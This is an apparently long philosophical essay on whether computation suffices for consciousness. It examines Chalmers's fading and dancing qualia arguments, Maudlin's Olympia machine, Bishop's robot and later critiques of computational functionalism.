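The third law concerns causal topology, the pattern of interaction among a system's parts, whatever the parts are and however they are connected. Chalmers lists the changes that preserve it:

- moving the system
- stretching, distorting, expanding or shrinking it
- replacing a small enough part with another that does the same local job, such as a neuron with a chip
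- replacing a causal link with one of another kind that keeps the same dependencies, such as a mechanical link in a telephone exchange with an electrical one
- anything else that leaves the pattern of interaction as it was

A property that survives all these changes is an organizational invariant. Most properties are not organizational invariants. An aeroplane brought down to the ground is no longer flying, even if its parts interact as before. A digestive system whose parts are replaced with pieces of metal that interact in the same pattern eventually stops breaking down food. Flying depends on height and digestion depends on chemistry, neither of which is part of causal topology.

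Chalmers claims that minds are different. For belief, learning and perception, he relies on philosophers such as David Lewis and David Armstrong, who define these states by their causal roles. By that definition, any system with the same causal topology has the same states, except where they depend on the outside world. For example, someone who knows that it is raining no longer knows it if we move them somewhere dry, even if their brain stays the same. But Chalmers doesn't think that a causal role defines experience, so he needs a separate argument for experience.

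Chalmers wants to establish organizational invariance, the principle that if a system has experiences, any system with the same fine-grained organization, in corresponding states at the relevant times, has exactly the same kind of experiences. He calls two such systems functional isomorphs. "Fine-grained" means detailed enough to determine what the system can do and the mechanisms it uses to do it. Describing the brain as two interacting hemispheres is much too coarse. Describing it at the level of neurons is probably fine enough, though Chalmers allows that a higher level might be enough or that we might need a lower one.

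This principle lets us infer that a system is conscious if it has the same organization as one we already take to be conscious. For a copy of a human brain, we therefore don't need a list of conscious computations, because the relevant computation is the one the original brain implements. The principle doesn't settle whether a machine that doesn't copy anything conscious is conscious. Chalmers notes that, taken alone, it is even compatible with his own organization being the only conscious one.

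Opponents of the principle think an isomorph could lack experience (absent qualia) or have different experiences (inverted qualia). Ned Block imagines the population of China organized like a brain, with each person using a radio to play the part of one neuron. Many people feel such a system couldn't be conscious. Chalmers replies that a lump of grey matter doesn't look like a promising source of experience either. If we sped the population up a million times and shrank it to the size of a head, it would look a lot like a brain. This reply weakens Block's example but gives no positive reason to think the population would be conscious.

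### Fading qualia

For a positive reason, Chalmers imagines a silicon isomorph of himself, called Robot, and supposes that it has no experience. Surgeons replace one of his neurons with a chip that gives the same electrical and chemical outputs for the same inputs. Then they replace a neighbouring neuron, and can now connect the two chips directly. They continue until no neurons are left. The argument goes like this:

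1. Suppose that Robot has no experience.
2. A series of systems leads from Chalmers to Robot. Each differs from the last by one neuron, and all have the same organization.
3. Somewhere in the series, experience either vanishes suddenly or fades out gradually.
4. It does not vanish suddenly.
5. If it fades, some system along the way is conscious and rational but wrong about almost everything it is experiencing.
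6. A conscious, rational system whose thinking is unimpaired is not so badly wrong about its own experience.
7. So the supposition is false, and Robot is conscious.

Chalmers calls the half-faded system Joe and imagines him at a basketball game. Joe has the same organization as Chalmers, so he exclaims about the bright red and yellow uniforms and may complain about the noise, as Chalmers would. But he experiences only a tepid pink and a distant rumble. Joe's judgments also follow from his organization, so he cannot find out that anything is missing.

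In support of step 4, Chalmers argues that if replacing one neuron made a whole field of experience vanish, the laws of nature would have to contain a jump unlike any we know of, and any particular place for it would be arbitrary. His answer to the objection that small causes sometimes have enormous effects, as in the weather, is that these effects still vary continuously with the cause. There are in-between values, so experience would again fade.

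John Searle describes a different outcome, in which the patient realizes that he is going blind and wants to cry out, but hears his own voice calmly telling the doctors that he sees a red object. Chalmers replies that nothing in the system supports this new belief. The remaining neurons are doing exactly what they did before, and Searle surely doesn't mean that the chips are having the thought. Such a large change in belief should appear somewhere in the processing.

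Some real people are this wrong about their own experience. Patients with blindness denial, for example, insist that they can see. But Chalmers says that these patients' reasoning is damaged, while Joe's is normal.

Another objection is that the argument proves too much, because a similar series might lead from a person to a giant lookup table. Chalmers answers that a table need not make the person's judgments, so the systems along the way need not be mistaken in the way Joe is. He also doubts that anyone could get from a brain to a table in small steps. If one table took over the neurons one at a time, the whole table would have to change at every step, so each step would be a large change even though it removed only one neuron.

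### Dancing qualia

Inverted qualia need a separate argument. If Robot sees blue where Chalmers sees red, the systems between them could see colours in between, and none of them would have to be wrong about how vivid or varied its experience is. For this case Chalmers adds a switch:

1. Suppose that a silicon isomorph has a blue experience where Chalmers has a red one.
2. Divide the series between them into ten stages, each replacing a tenth of the brain. Ten unnoticeable differences can't add up to the difference between red and blue. So two neighbouring systems must have experiences different enough that one person who had both would notice.
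3. Take the silicon circuit that distinguishes one neighbour from the other and install it in the other's head, next to the neural circuit that does the same job. Add a switch that determines which circuit drives the rest of the brain.
4. Flipping the switch turns one system into the other, except for an idle circuit, so the experience changes from red to blue.
5. The organization is the same before and after, so the person goes on just as they would have without the flip. They don't say that anything has happened, and they don't think it either. If we flip the switch back and forth, the colours dance before their eyes and they notice nothing.
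6. A rational person who is paying attention would notice such a large change.
7. So the supposition is false.

Step 4 depends on the idle circuit making no difference to experience. Chalmers says the circuit contributes nothing to the processing.

Chalmers keeps the circuit to about a tenth of the brain because, if the switch replaced half the brain, one could say that it created a new person, who wouldn't notice a change. The same set-up also works against absent qualia, with an experience that switches between vivid and faint, and he finds it more convincing than the story of Joe.

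Chalmers admits some loopholes. An isomorph might see a very slightly darker red, since nobody would notice the switch. Its experience might also differ at the edges of the visual field, where the person isn't attending. In 1995, Ronald Rensink, Kevin O'Regan and James Clark reported experiments showing that people can miss quite large changes in a picture if they aren't concentrating on what changes. Chalmers thinks these possibilities lead only to unattractive theories, because it would be strange if small inversions were possible and larger ones weren't.

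Differences in speed are a more practical loophole. A brain wouldn't work with a circuit that runs a thousand times slower, so we can't use the switch to test whether a change of speed alone would change the experience. The fading argument does cover changes of speed, but it only supports the conclusion that the slower system is conscious, not that it experiences red in the same way. Anyone who expects a slow computer emulation to have the same experiences as the original has to rely on Chalmers's further judgment that it would be arbitrary for speed to matter when nothing else does.

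### Would anyone notice?

Both arguments depend mainly on step 6. Schwitzgebel (2010), in *Chalmers's Fading/Dancing Qualia and Self-Knowledge*, rejects it for the case with the switch. He doesn't find it absurd that introspection should miss a real change in experience if what passes from the back of the brain to the front is exactly the same after the flip. A commenter on his post defended Chalmers, correctly pointing out that Chalmers never claimed the scenario was contradictory. But its implausibility then depends on how far we trust introspection, and our reasons for trusting it come from people with ordinary brains.

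This is a particular problem for the argument about Joe, because anyone who starts by supposing that Robot has no experience already disbelieves Robot's reports. Joe makes the same reports, and the same organization produces them, so there must be some other reason to believe him. Chalmers answers that in Robot's case there is nobody to be wrong, while Joe is a conscious subject, and conscious subjects who reason well generally know what their experiences are like. But someone who thinks the material matters can reply that replacing it is what would make a subject's judgments stop matching their experience.

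Chalmers's best reply is that this has a consequence that is very hard to accept. The molecules in our neurons change all the time without affecting what the neurons do. If a change from neurons to silicon could alter an experience without our noticing, a change of molecules might too, and the colours we experience could be switching back and forth right now. Most of us would deny this on the grounds that we would have noticed, but that is step 6. A critic could say that only large differences in material matter, but would then have to explain how large and why.

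Carrying out the experiment wouldn't settle the dispute, because the subject would report a constant red whether or not the experience changed. Chalmers says we already know the subject would report this, and he thinks the report would be hard evidence to dispute. But it shouldn't persuade anyone who doubts step 6.

Mogensen (2024), in *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, attacks what he calls perhaps the strongest argument that consciousness doesn't require any particular material. He assumes that consciousness is vague at its boundaries and that conscious neural activity has a particular kind of holistic structure. Roughly, the vague boundary means that the series need not contain a last conscious system, just as there is no single grain whose removal stops a pile of sand from being a heap. And if the neural activity supports experience only as a whole, the colours needn't dim one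 by one as the chips go in. The system could then go from fully conscious to borderline without any stage at which Joe definitely has experiences and is definitely wrong about them.

Mogensen first develops this reply on the view that borderline statements are neither true nor false, then argues that it doesn't need that view. He regards the assumption about holistic structure as the weakest part of his reply. He claims to have shown only that we should be less confident that systems with a very different physical composition from ours can be conscious, not that silicon can't be.

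Chalmers had already doubted that it could be indeterminate whether a system is conscious. It can be indeterminate whether a man is bald because baldness is just a matter of how much hair he has, but Chalmers doesn't think facts about experience consist of more basic facts in this way. That reply will appeal to dualists more than to materialists.

Vague boundaries also don't help with inverted qualia, since someone who sees blue is as definitely conscious as someone who sees red. With absent qualia, vague boundaries may help even against the switch, which could take a system from conscious to borderline and back. Afterwards the person would wrongly remember an unbroken experience, but this mistake about the past is easier to accept than failing to see a colour change in front of them.

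### Could anything else do a neuron's job?

Both thought experiments assume that a chip can do everything relevant that a neuron does. The neuroscientist Anil Seth, who connects consciousness with being a living organism, is among those who doubt this. Besides turning inputs into outputs, a neuron uses energy, repairs itself and responds to the chemistry around it, all of which can affect when it fires. Seth doubts that we can cleanly separate what a brain does from what it is. A replacement that matched a neuron in every relevant way might have to be very like a living cell.

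Chalmers considers a simpler version of this objection, that silicon might not be capable of the task or that a chip might have no room to store the chemicals it must release. He replies that a small store would be enough, because the argument needs the systems to match for only a few seconds, and that we can imagine enlarging the whole system. More generally, his principle is that any isomorph of a conscious system has the same experiences, which is still true if no silicon isomorph can exist. Mogensen likewise notes that the principle allows for the possibility that only things made of neurons, glia and the like can be conscious, because nothing else could have the required organization.

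So the principle could be true even if Seth is right about replacement. But it would then matter far less in practice, because it wouldn't imply that any computer could be conscious. It would also lose much of its support, since the series from Chalmers to Robot wouldn't exist. Chalmers says that gradual replacement will presumably be possible between some systems, and that it would be arbitrary for the principle to hold only for those. That is reasonable, but if the possible replacements are all living cells, they give little support for extending the principle to silicon.

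Saad (2024), in *In Search of a Biological Crux for AI Consciousness*, distinguishes several views that people run together here. He proposes that the dispute about machines should focus on what he calls the biological requirement, which is that, at least under our laws of nature, nothing has an experience without having a biological state. He doesn't argue that the requirement is true. His point is that very different theories imply it:

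- Experience may depend on biological states alone.
- It may depend on biological states together with something else, such as the features of the environment that the brain is tracking.
- It may depend entirely on functional organization, but an organization that only a functioning brain can produce. Saad calls this a "tethering" view.

The doubts about replacing neurons support the tethering view, which is compatible with organizational invariance. The other views conflict with invariance if a non-biological isomorph is possible. Showing only that chips can't replace neurons would therefore give a reason to doubt that computers can be conscious, but not to reject Chalmers's law.

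Brain research on its own can't easily decide among these views. Saad points out that a neural state that perfectly matched consciousness in humans might also perfectly match some functional state, which might be what matters. Chalmers had made a similar point about Francis Crick and Christof Koch's proposal linking experience to 40-hertz oscillations in the cortex. The oscillations were interesting because they might help make information available to the rest of the brain, and we have no reason to expect the same oscillations to produce experience in a test tube.

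Chalmers argues that the stronger biological views are themselves arbitrary. If awareness isn't enough for consciousness, some further factor, which he calls the X-factor, must be necessary. It could be living within a hundred million miles of a star, or being Australian. Both are true of Chalmers, so he can't rule them out from his own case, but they complicate the law without explaining anything. He thinks that requiring biology is no better, and compares it to adding a clause to Newton's laws that would exempt gold objects from the rule about equal and opposite reactions.

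This argument seems too quick, and Chalmers himself calls it somewhat tentative. Being alive is not as obviously irrelevant as being Australian, because Seth and others have an account of what it contributes. On that account, feelings have to do with an organism regulating its own body. Chalmers's comparison is fair only if that account is wrong, and the comparison can't show that it is.

A reader commenting on Mogensen's paper on the Effective Altruism Forum offered a different argument. If mental states are neuroscientific kinds, we can be sure that aliens without neurons aren't conscious, even before we meet any and see how they behave. The reader finds this wild, and it is a good reason not to require neurons. It is a weaker objection to Saad's requirement, since an alien without neurons could still be alive.

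### From organization to computation

If organizational invariance is true, Chalmers needs only a few more steps to bring in computation, using combinatorial-state automata (CSAs), the automata with separate parts:

1. Experience depends only on a system's fine-grained causal topology.
2. A CSA can specify a causal topology: which parts a system has, what states they can be in and how they affect one another.
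3. Each part of the brain has only finitely many states that matter to the others, so some CSA specifies the brain's topology.
4. Whatever implements this CSA has the same topology.
5. So whatever implements it has the same experiences.

Chalmers calls the general conclusion computational sufficiency, the claim that the right computational structure is enough for a mind. He doesn't name a program that would be sufficient, but argues that there must be at least one. He also uses this conclusion to answer the objection that a simulated mind is no more a mind than a simulated hurricane is a hurricane. Being a hurricane isn't an organizational invariant, because it requires wind and air, so a computer can only simulate one. If experience is an invariant, a simulation with the right causal topology has it.

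Step 3 may seem doubtful because the quantities in a brain appear to vary continuously. Chalmers replies that the brain is noisy, so its proper functioning can't depend on the tenth decimal place of any quantity. A model with finitely many values might not do exactly what a particular brain does on a particular occasion, but it would do something the brain might have done if the noise had been slightly different. This is plausible, but the principle of organizational invariance covers only exact isomorphs, and such a model isn't one. Chalmers therefore needs a further claim from *The Conscious Mind*, that experience would also survive gradual changes to the organization itself. He only briefly sketches an argument for this claim, modeled on the fading qualia argument.

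Step 4 raises the question of whether a simulation on an ordinary computer has the same organization as the brain. Each neuron in a brain responds to the activity around it, but in a typical simulation, as another reader of Mogensen's paper pointed out, a central loop updates the simulated neurons. If we count the loop as part of the organization, the computer is organized differently from the brain, but if we leave it out, the simulated neurons may never change at all.

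Chalmers discusses a similar case in reply to Searle's Chinese room, in which someone who knows no Chinese produces Chinese answers by following rules for manipulating symbols. Chalmers imagines replacing each neuron in a brain with a tiny demon that does the same work. He then merges neighbouring demons until only one is left, which updates a slip of paper for every neuron. He says this demon is only a "causal facilitator", which makes sure that the marks on the slips depend on one another as the states of the neurons did. In his view, the experiences belong to the whole system, and the demon doesn't share them, just as it wouldn't share the experiences of an ant that crawled into its skull.

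For Chalmers, two parts interact in the relevant way if the later state of one depends on the earlier state of the other, even if something else carries the influence between them. Someone who thinks the parts must act on each other directly will object when Chalmers starts merging the demons. His definition of causal topology leaves out how the connections work, which favours his reading. But a definition that required direct action would exclude most digital computers, and the thought experiments with chips can't settle which definition is right, because those chips act on their neighbours directly and so meet both.

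### A law of nature, not of logic

Chalmers claims only that the laws of nature rule out isomorphs without experience. He can't claim that such isomorphs are logically impossible, because a zombie is an isomorph of a person, and his case against materialism depends on zombies being logically possible. The thought experiments also couldn't support more than a natural law, because they start from the observation that a particular person, or some biological system, is conscious.

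Imagining a brain built out of beer cans that has no experience doesn't refute the principle, because the imagined world may have different laws. A critic would have to argue that our laws allow such a brain to lack experience. Chalmers also can't use the principle to say what a brain would experience in a world with other laws connecting matter and mind, where an exact copy of a human brain might feel nothing.

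Programmers can give a simulated world any physics they like, but the computer that runs it is in our world. If Chalmers is right, our world's bridging laws determine whether anyone in the simulation is conscious.

### Information with two aspects

Invariance can't be a basic law either, since it concerns organizations as complicated as a brain's. It also doesn't settle how simple an organization can be before experience disappears, or why a given organization goes with one kind of experience and not another. In chapter 8 of *The Conscious Mind*, Chalmers suggests that the basic law might concern information. He warns that the ideas there are the most likely in the book to be entirely wrong.

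Chalmers adapts his notion of information from the mathematician Claude Shannon. Information in this sense depends on which of a range of possible states something is in and how those states differ from one another, not on what they mean. Chalmers identifies information in physical objects using the anthropologist Gregory Bateson's slogan that information is a difference that makes a difference. A light switch can be in infinitely many positions, but it counts as having two states because its position only affects whether the lamp is on or off. A compact disc has an enormous number of states, one for each possible pattern of bits, and a scratch too small for the player to detect doesn't change the disc's state.

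Experiences also differ from one another systematically. The colours we can experience vary along three dimensions, and the brain's processing of colour has the same structure. Chalmers suggests that these are a single space of information with two aspects, one physical and one experiential. The basic law would be that at least some of the information in the physical world has an experiential aspect.

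This would fit his other laws. Two isomorphs contain the same differences that make a difference, and so the same information, which would explain why they have the same experiences. Structural coherence would also follow if the law applied to the information available for controlling behaviour.

Chalmers says he arrived at the idea through a further argument. A visual system's later stages have access only to a location in the space of colours, not to wavelengths of light or the firing rates of neurons. If we asked such a system how it tells red from green, it could only answer that they are different and that it just knows. This might explain why people find the qualities of experience so hard to describe. Chalmers thinks that if information explains what we say about experience, it may well be the basis of experience too, because otherwise it would be a strange coincidence that what we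 say is right.

If all information has an experiential aspect, experience is nearly everywhere. A thermostat has three states, which lead to heating, cooling or doing nothing, so it would have three very simple experiences, without thought or any sense of self. There is information wherever one thing affects another, so there would be experience even in an electron. Chalmers prefers not to call a rock conscious, but it would contain systems that are. He accepts that this is a form of panpsychism, though he is much less confident of it than of dualism.

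He defends it partly on the grounds that any cutoff for consciousness looks arbitrary as we go from people to mice, then to slugs and finally to thermostats. Other fundamental properties, such as mass, occur in simple things as well as complicated ones.

Brains are a harder case for Chalmers than thermostats. Most of the information in a brain is not part of its owner's experience, so it would have to belong to other subjects in the same head. We can also usually find many slightly different sets of information in the same object by tracing a different causal pathway or grouping the effects differently. Each person's brain might then support many subjects with almost the same experiences as that person.

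Chalmers could avoid this by restricting the law. He considers counting only information that the system amplifies, so that it makes a large difference later on, or only information that involves certain "active" or "natural" kinds of causation. He doesn't adopt any of these restrictions. The unrestricted law doesn't require anyone to choose which systems are conscious, but it implies far more subjects than anyone expected, whereas a restriction would have to be justified. Either way, the law needs a rule for when a physical object contains a given set of information, and he leaves that rule informal too.

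## Whether unused machinery can matter to experience, 1989–2026

Chalmers requires that a system would have followed the program's rules even in states it never entered and on inputs it never received, so that a rock doesn't count as running every program. This requirement makes sense for computers, because a calculator should be able to do more than one sum. But in a bridging law, it makes whether someone has a toothache at noon depend partly on what idle parts of them would have done at noon if things had gone differently.

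In *Computation and Consciousness*, Maudlin (1989) argues that experience can't depend on idle parts in this way. Chalmers mentions the paper in a footnote to his later reply to Putnam and says that it needs an in-depth treatment of its own.

### Olympia

Maudlin asks how little a machine can do and still run a program. He supposes that running a certain Turing machine program on a certain tape always produces a toothache. The program is a table of rules. For each internal state of the machine and each symbol under its head, the table gives the symbol to write, where to move and which state to enter next.

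He doesn't rely on the feeling that strange materials can't be conscious. For all he knows, water in pipes could have a toothache, because he finds it just as hard to understand how neurons have one. He also rules out tricks like Putnam's, since a rock on a table doesn't change state in his sense merely because the time is now 12:01.

Maudlin starts with Klara, a machine that runs the program in the ordinary way. It can be made of anything, but he imagines clockwork, perhaps as large as the solar system. Its tape is a row of water troughs, each storing one bit by being full or empty. He then builds a second machine, Olympia, in two stages.

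The first stage only replays Klara's run. We know in advance which troughs she visits on this tape, so we can arrange them in the order she visits them. If she returns to a trough, we add another at the later place and join the two with a pipe, so that they fill and empty together. An arm with a hose can now make all of Klara's changes by moving once from left to right. It might empty the first trough, leave the second alone, fill the third, and then fill the fourth, which is piped to the first. The arm would make the same movements whatever the troughs contained.

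The second stage restores the counterfactuals. Beside each trough we put a copy of Klara, set to the state the original would be in at that step, with a block of wood jamming its gears. A chain joins the block to a float in the trough. A latch holds the float at the level the water should have when the arm arrives, and the arm releases the latch as it passes. In the example, the latch holds the fourth float down even though that trough starts full, because the arm will have emptied it by then. The float stays still unless the water is at the wrong level, in which case it moves and pulls out the block, that copy of Klara takes over, and another chain stops the arm. One more copy stands at the end of the row to carry on when the arm has finished.

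Olympia now does what the program requires on every possible tape. Maudlin counts her as in a given program state if a running copy of Klara is in that state, or if the arm is over a trough that Klara would visit in that state. All the program's rules are then true of her, including those she never uses. But on the original tape, the only activity is the arm moving and the latches opening.

### Three claims that can't all be true

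Maudlin presents the difficulty as a conflict between three claims:

1. **Sufficiency:** anything that runs the right program on the right tape has a toothache while it does so.
2. **Necessity:** nothing has a toothache unless it is performing some nontrivial computation.
3. **Supervenience:** two systems that go through exactly the same physical activity over a period have the same experiences, if any, over that period.

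The sufficiency condition implies that Olympia has a toothache as she runs on the original tape. Removing the copies of Klara doesn't change how the arm moves, so supervenience implies that the toothache is still there. But without the copies, the arm does the same thing whatever the troughs contain. This is as trivial as a computation can be, so the necessity condition implies that there is no toothache.

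Chalmers's law says only that certain computations are sufficient for experience, so he could deny that they are necessary and accept that the bare arm has a toothache, but this wouldn't help him much. Suppose another program, sufficient for a tickle, made the same changes to the same troughs. If we gave the arm standby machinery for that program instead, then by sufficiency it would have a tickle. By supervenience, the idle machinery makes no difference to experience, so the arm would have both the toothache and the tickle whichever machinery stood beside it.

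Maudlin supports the remaining claim, supervenience, by pointing out that stimulating part of the brain produces a pain or a visual experience at that moment. He needs only a modest consequence of supervenience, that an object can't affect what a system experiences without interacting with the system.

Removing a solar system's worth of clockwork may seem like a large change, so he gives two smaller ones. In the first, we hang a thin piece of metal between the gears of each jammed Klara, touching nothing. If the wooden block ever came out, the metal would jam the gears again. The block never comes out on this tape, but the counterfactuals are now false, so the toothache should be gone. In the second, the chains slowly rust as Olympia repeats her run. Eventually they would snap if pulled, and from then on she should feel nothing, although no movement has changed.

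A computationalist could say that when the counterfactuals differ, the physical process differs too. Maudlin answers with the example of a pinball table. If we remove pins that the ball never touches, the ball still follows the same path for the same reasons, although removing them might change the path of a ball launched differently.

Maudlin then applies the argument to brains. Suppose two recordings of every neuron in someone's brain match exactly, but between them the person lost a connection that played no part in the recorded activity. Researchers would surely infer that the experience was the same both times. According to Maudlin, a computationalist has to allow that the person might have been conscious the first time and not the second. A law under which experience changes gradually with organization could avoid such a sudden loss, but the unused connection would still make some difference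 to experience.

### Bishop's robot

Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, makes a similar argument directly against Chalmers. He begins with one of Alan Turing's examples, a wheel that clicks round a third of a turn each second unless a brake stops it. Its rules branch because its next move depends on the brake. But if we know the brake will stay off, the wheel repeats positions 1, 2, 3. In the same way, any program running on known inputs goes through a single sequence of states, which Putnam's construction can match.

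Bishop imagines a robot whose program copies the fine-grained organization of a conscious system. The robot looks at a red square that never changes and keeps reporting its colour. Its program also contains branches for other inputs, such as a blue square. Bishop deletes these one at a time, until the program is a fixed series of steps. The deletions don't change the states the robot goes through. If its experience of bright red faded along the way, the cause would be the deletion of instructions that it was never going to carry out.

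Bishop finds this implausible, so he concludes that the first and last robots have the same experience. By Putnam's construction, any open physical system also goes through the last robot's states. So either every such system has the robot's experiences, or the program never produced them. Bishop takes this to refute functionalism.

Bishop models his argument on fading qualia, but Chalmers's series of cases changes the material and keeps the organization fixed, while Bishop's changes the organization and keeps the activity fixed. Chalmers can say that a half-faded person would still make all the usual judgments and would therefore be badly wrong. Bishop can't say this about his robots without begging the question, because for Chalmers, having a belief also depends on organization. Chalmers replied that the deletions would plausibly destroy the robot's beliefs along with its experience. Bishop's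 argument therefore depends on something like Maudlin's supervenience claim.

Bishop also considers the objection that the last robot is just a clockwork toy, since it no longer responds to its input. He imagines a fault that leaves the first robot's image memory stuck on the red square, so that it reports red whatever is in front of it. Its program and the numbers it reads are the same as before, so its experience should be too. That seems right, but the faulty robot still has all its branches, and other numbers in the memory would lead to different processing. It has kept its internal organization, like a person whose eyes have failed.

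The argument also has a gap at the end. The last robot still contains a computer in which each state causes the next, while the rock only goes through a series of conditions that we can label to match. Bishop thinks this difference doesn't matter, because the hardware doesn't affect which computational states occur. But someone who believes that experience depends on actual activity can accept all of his deletions and still deny that the rock is conscious.

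### Recordings and reruns

Chalmers gives up supervenience. He had already denied that a videotape of his life would be a mind, because it can only run one way. In response to Bishop, he compared an ordinary person, a blind person and a humanoid preprogrammed to go through one series of brain states. He found it most plausible that the first two are conscious and the humanoid isn't. He admitted that it is hard at first to see how a mere possibility could affect experience, but it is also hard to see how any physical property could. If a brute law of nature links physical properties to experience, that law may include dispositions (what a system would do in other circumstances).

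This position is consistent, but the videotape is weak evidence for it. A videotape lacks alternatives, but its frames also don't cause one another, so painting over one wouldn't change the next. Someone who thinks that experience requires a chain of actual causes will therefore also deny that the videotape is conscious. Comparing Olympia with and without the pieces of metal is a better test because only the counterfactuals differ, and it is much harder to believe that the experience changes in that case.

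Giving up supervenience also fits badly with Chalmers's dancing qualia argument, in which he ignored the idle circuit because it contributes nothing to the processing. The jammed copies of Klara contribute nothing either. He can reply that the copies would start up by themselves if the tape were different, while the idle circuit needs someone to flip a switch. But that reply makes a part's readiness to respond the deciding factor, so he can no longer ignore a part just because it contributes nothing to the processing.

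How a computer repeats a day of a simulated brain's activity makes a difference. It could load the stored states one after another, like the frames of a film, or it could return to the starting state, feed in the recorded inputs and calculate everything again. In the recalculation, each state produces the next, and a different input would still change what follows. Chalmers and Maudlin therefore have no reason to treat the recalculation differently from the original run, but both have reason to exclude replaying the stored states.

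*Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (Kanai and Ma, 2026) compares a small system with a recording of its output. The system has two bits, *x* and *y*, takes an input bit *u*, and outputs *x*. At each step *x* takes *y*'s old value, while *y* becomes 1 if *x* and *u* differed and 0 if they matched. If it starts with *x* = 0 and *y* = 1 and the input is always 0, the output is 0, 1, 0, 1. A "trace player" that stores these four digits gives the same output. But if the second input had been 1, the system would have given 0, 1, 0, 0, and the player would still have given 0, 1, 0, 1.

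Chalmers's preprogrammed humanoid falls between a film and a rerun if each of its states triggers the next. Chalmers excludes it because it could not have run any other way. Maudlin's argument leaves its status open, since he allows that experience may require counterfactuals, as long as the physical activity itself supports them.

### Does Olympia run the program?

The other replies are attempts to keep supervenience by rejecting an assumption Maudlin makes in building Olympia, that having the right dispositions is all it takes to run a program. If Olympia isn't running the program, sufficiency doesn't imply that the machine has a toothache, and the conflict disappears.

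In *The Causal History of Computational Activity*, Barnes (1991) requires the input to be an active cause of the computation. Olympia fails this test because the water doesn't guide the arm. One could object that a full trough holds up its float, and that the arm would stop if the float fell. Barnes therefore needs to distinguish causing an activity from merely not interrupting it.

It also doesn't cover every case. Suppose we leave all the robot's tests of its input in place and delete only the instructions that would have run if the results had been different. The input still guides each step, so the robot meets Barnes's condition, but it no longer has the original program. The same is true of the brain that loses an unused connection.

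In *Conscious Computations*, Hardcastle objects that Maudlin misunderstands the difference between an algorithm for computing a function and the actual computations. If experience accompanies the actual computations, the unused parts of an algorithm needn't matter. But the bridging law then has to identify a computation without referring to those unused parts, and many programs can produce the same run.

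Klein (2008) states the conflict in *Dispositional implementation solves the superfluous structure problem*: "Consciousness supervenes on activity; computation supervenes on structure." He rejects the second claim. On his theory, the activity of computing depends entirely on changes in the intrinsic properties of the material that does it, so it requires no extra structure.

Fragility, an ordinary disposition, shows why this might help. A wine glass packed in foam is still fragile, although it wouldn't break if dropped, because fragility depends on the glass itself. Likewise, a piece of metal hanging near a gear doesn't change the gear's own dispositions, even if it would stop the gear from turning. Deleting unused instructions is a harder case because it changes the computer itself. If the instructions count as part of the material that does the computing, idle structure matters again. If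 they don't, the parts that do change must have rich enough dispositions to determine which program is running.

Kanai and Ma make this last requirement explicit. They keep counterfactuals in their account of consciousness, but only parts active in producing the present state may carry them. In a computer running their two-bit example, the register that stores *y* meets the condition, because the computer reads and rewrites it at every step. The trace player has too few counterfactuals, and Olympia has them in idle parts. Kanai and Ma describe Olympia's arm as the idle part, which is a slip, since the arm is what moves. The condition makes sense if we apply it to the jammed copies of Klara instead.

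They say idle machinery fails their general test for a system's real states, partly because the test requires interventions to change those states in a lawful way. But Olympia seems to pass that part of the test, because whenever we change the water level in a trough, the right copy of Klara takes over. The requirement that parts be active therefore looks like an extra condition that needs its own justification.

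It is also hard to apply to ordinary software. In the two-bit example, the same few components handle every input. In a program with many branches, the instructions for other inputs stay in memory unread, and are as idle as the jammed Klaras. The program loses many of its counterfactuals if those instructions don't count, but if they do, it isn't clear why the Klaras shouldn't count too. A simulation that applies the same rule to every neuron at every step is closer to the two-bit example and has less of this problem.

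Chalmers could also exclude Olympia without mentioning activity, by using the uniformity clause he suggested for his own definition. The clause requires a single mechanism behind each transition, but Olympia uses the arm for a transition on one tape and a copy of Klara for the same transition on another. However, the clause wouldn't prevent a single unused connection from mattering to experience.

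### Why the problem is still open

Campero and colleagues include this problem in their 2025 classification of fourteen objections to consciousness in digital computers. They think a version of it remains even if we can say exactly which systems compute and agree that a videotape doesn't, because computation depends on what could have happened, while consciousness seems to depend only on what does happen. They class it as an objection to computational functionalism that doesn't directly rule out conscious computers. This fits Maudlin's conclusion, since he allows that silicon and hydraulic brains may be conscious because of what their parts actually do to one another.

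As evidence that only actual activity matters to experience, Campero and colleagues repeat Klein's point that anaesthetics presumably work by stopping brain activity that would otherwise have happened, not by disabling neurons that weren't going to fire anyway. But this shows only that changing the activity can remove experience, not that experience would stay the same if the change affected only inactive neurons.

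They also mention reasons for doubt. In an artificial network, a value of 0 and a neuron that doesn't fire both carry information, so something inactive can still be relevant. Kanai and Ma face this difficulty too. A computer may read the stored 0 for a silent neuron at every step, which makes that part of the simulation active, while the silent neuron in the brain sends nothing. Kanai and Ma's condition could then count the simulated neuron and leave out the real one.

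A direct experiment would disable only neurons that were going to stay silent and then ask the person whether anything had changed. But the neurons that do fire produce the answer, so if their activity stayed the same, the person would give the same answer whether or not the experience had changed.

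## The charge that the choice of conscious computations is arbitrary, 1996–2024

Critics also object to the second step of a bridging law, from computation to experience. Some think any such law would be too strange or too complicated to be a basic law of nature. Others think nothing in nature determines the level of detail, the mapping or the boundary that the law would need.

### Could the law be basic?

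The complaint about strange laws is older than Chalmers's proposal. Smart (1959), in *Sensations and Brain Processes*, argued that sensations just are brain processes. His main reason was Occam's razor, the principle that we shouldn't assume more kinds of thing than we need. Science was increasingly explaining organisms as physical and chemical mechanisms, and he found it unbelievable that this would work for everything except sensations. He borrowed Herbert Feigl's phrase "nomological danglers" for such leftover sensations, because laws would attach them to the brain without giving them any role in how it works.

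Smart thought the laws themselves would be odd too. He expected new basic laws to relate simple things, such as particles, and couldn't believe in one that tied a sensation to an arrangement of billions of neurons. This was his answer to people who sometimes asked why there couldn't be new psychophysical laws, just as the laws of electricity and magnetism had once been new.

Chalmers replies that the basic laws of physics are unexplained too, but this doesn't answer Smart's objection, which is about complexity. Chalmers mostly agrees with Smart on that point. He thinks an ultimate theory couldn't be a long list of brain states and the experiences they produce, any more than physics could be a record of where various objects have been.

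Such a list would be long. Percy puts the human brain at about 10¹¹ neurons and 10¹⁴ connections. Identifying one neuron among 10¹¹ takes about 37 bits, so just recording where each connection leads would take about 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits, or roughly 460 terabytes. A law of the form "whatever implements this automaton has this experience" would have to include all of that data for one person's brain, and everyone else would need a separate law. A law about computations can be short only if some short rule specifies the experience for any automaton, and nobody has found such a rule.

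Chalmers assumes that basic laws are uniform in space and time. This is part of his reason for rejecting rival theories, such as the theory that people are conscious only in odd-numbered years. He likens this to choosing evolution over the theory that the world began fifty years ago, complete with fossils and memories. No observation could refute that theory, but it is so contrived that we have no reason to believe it.

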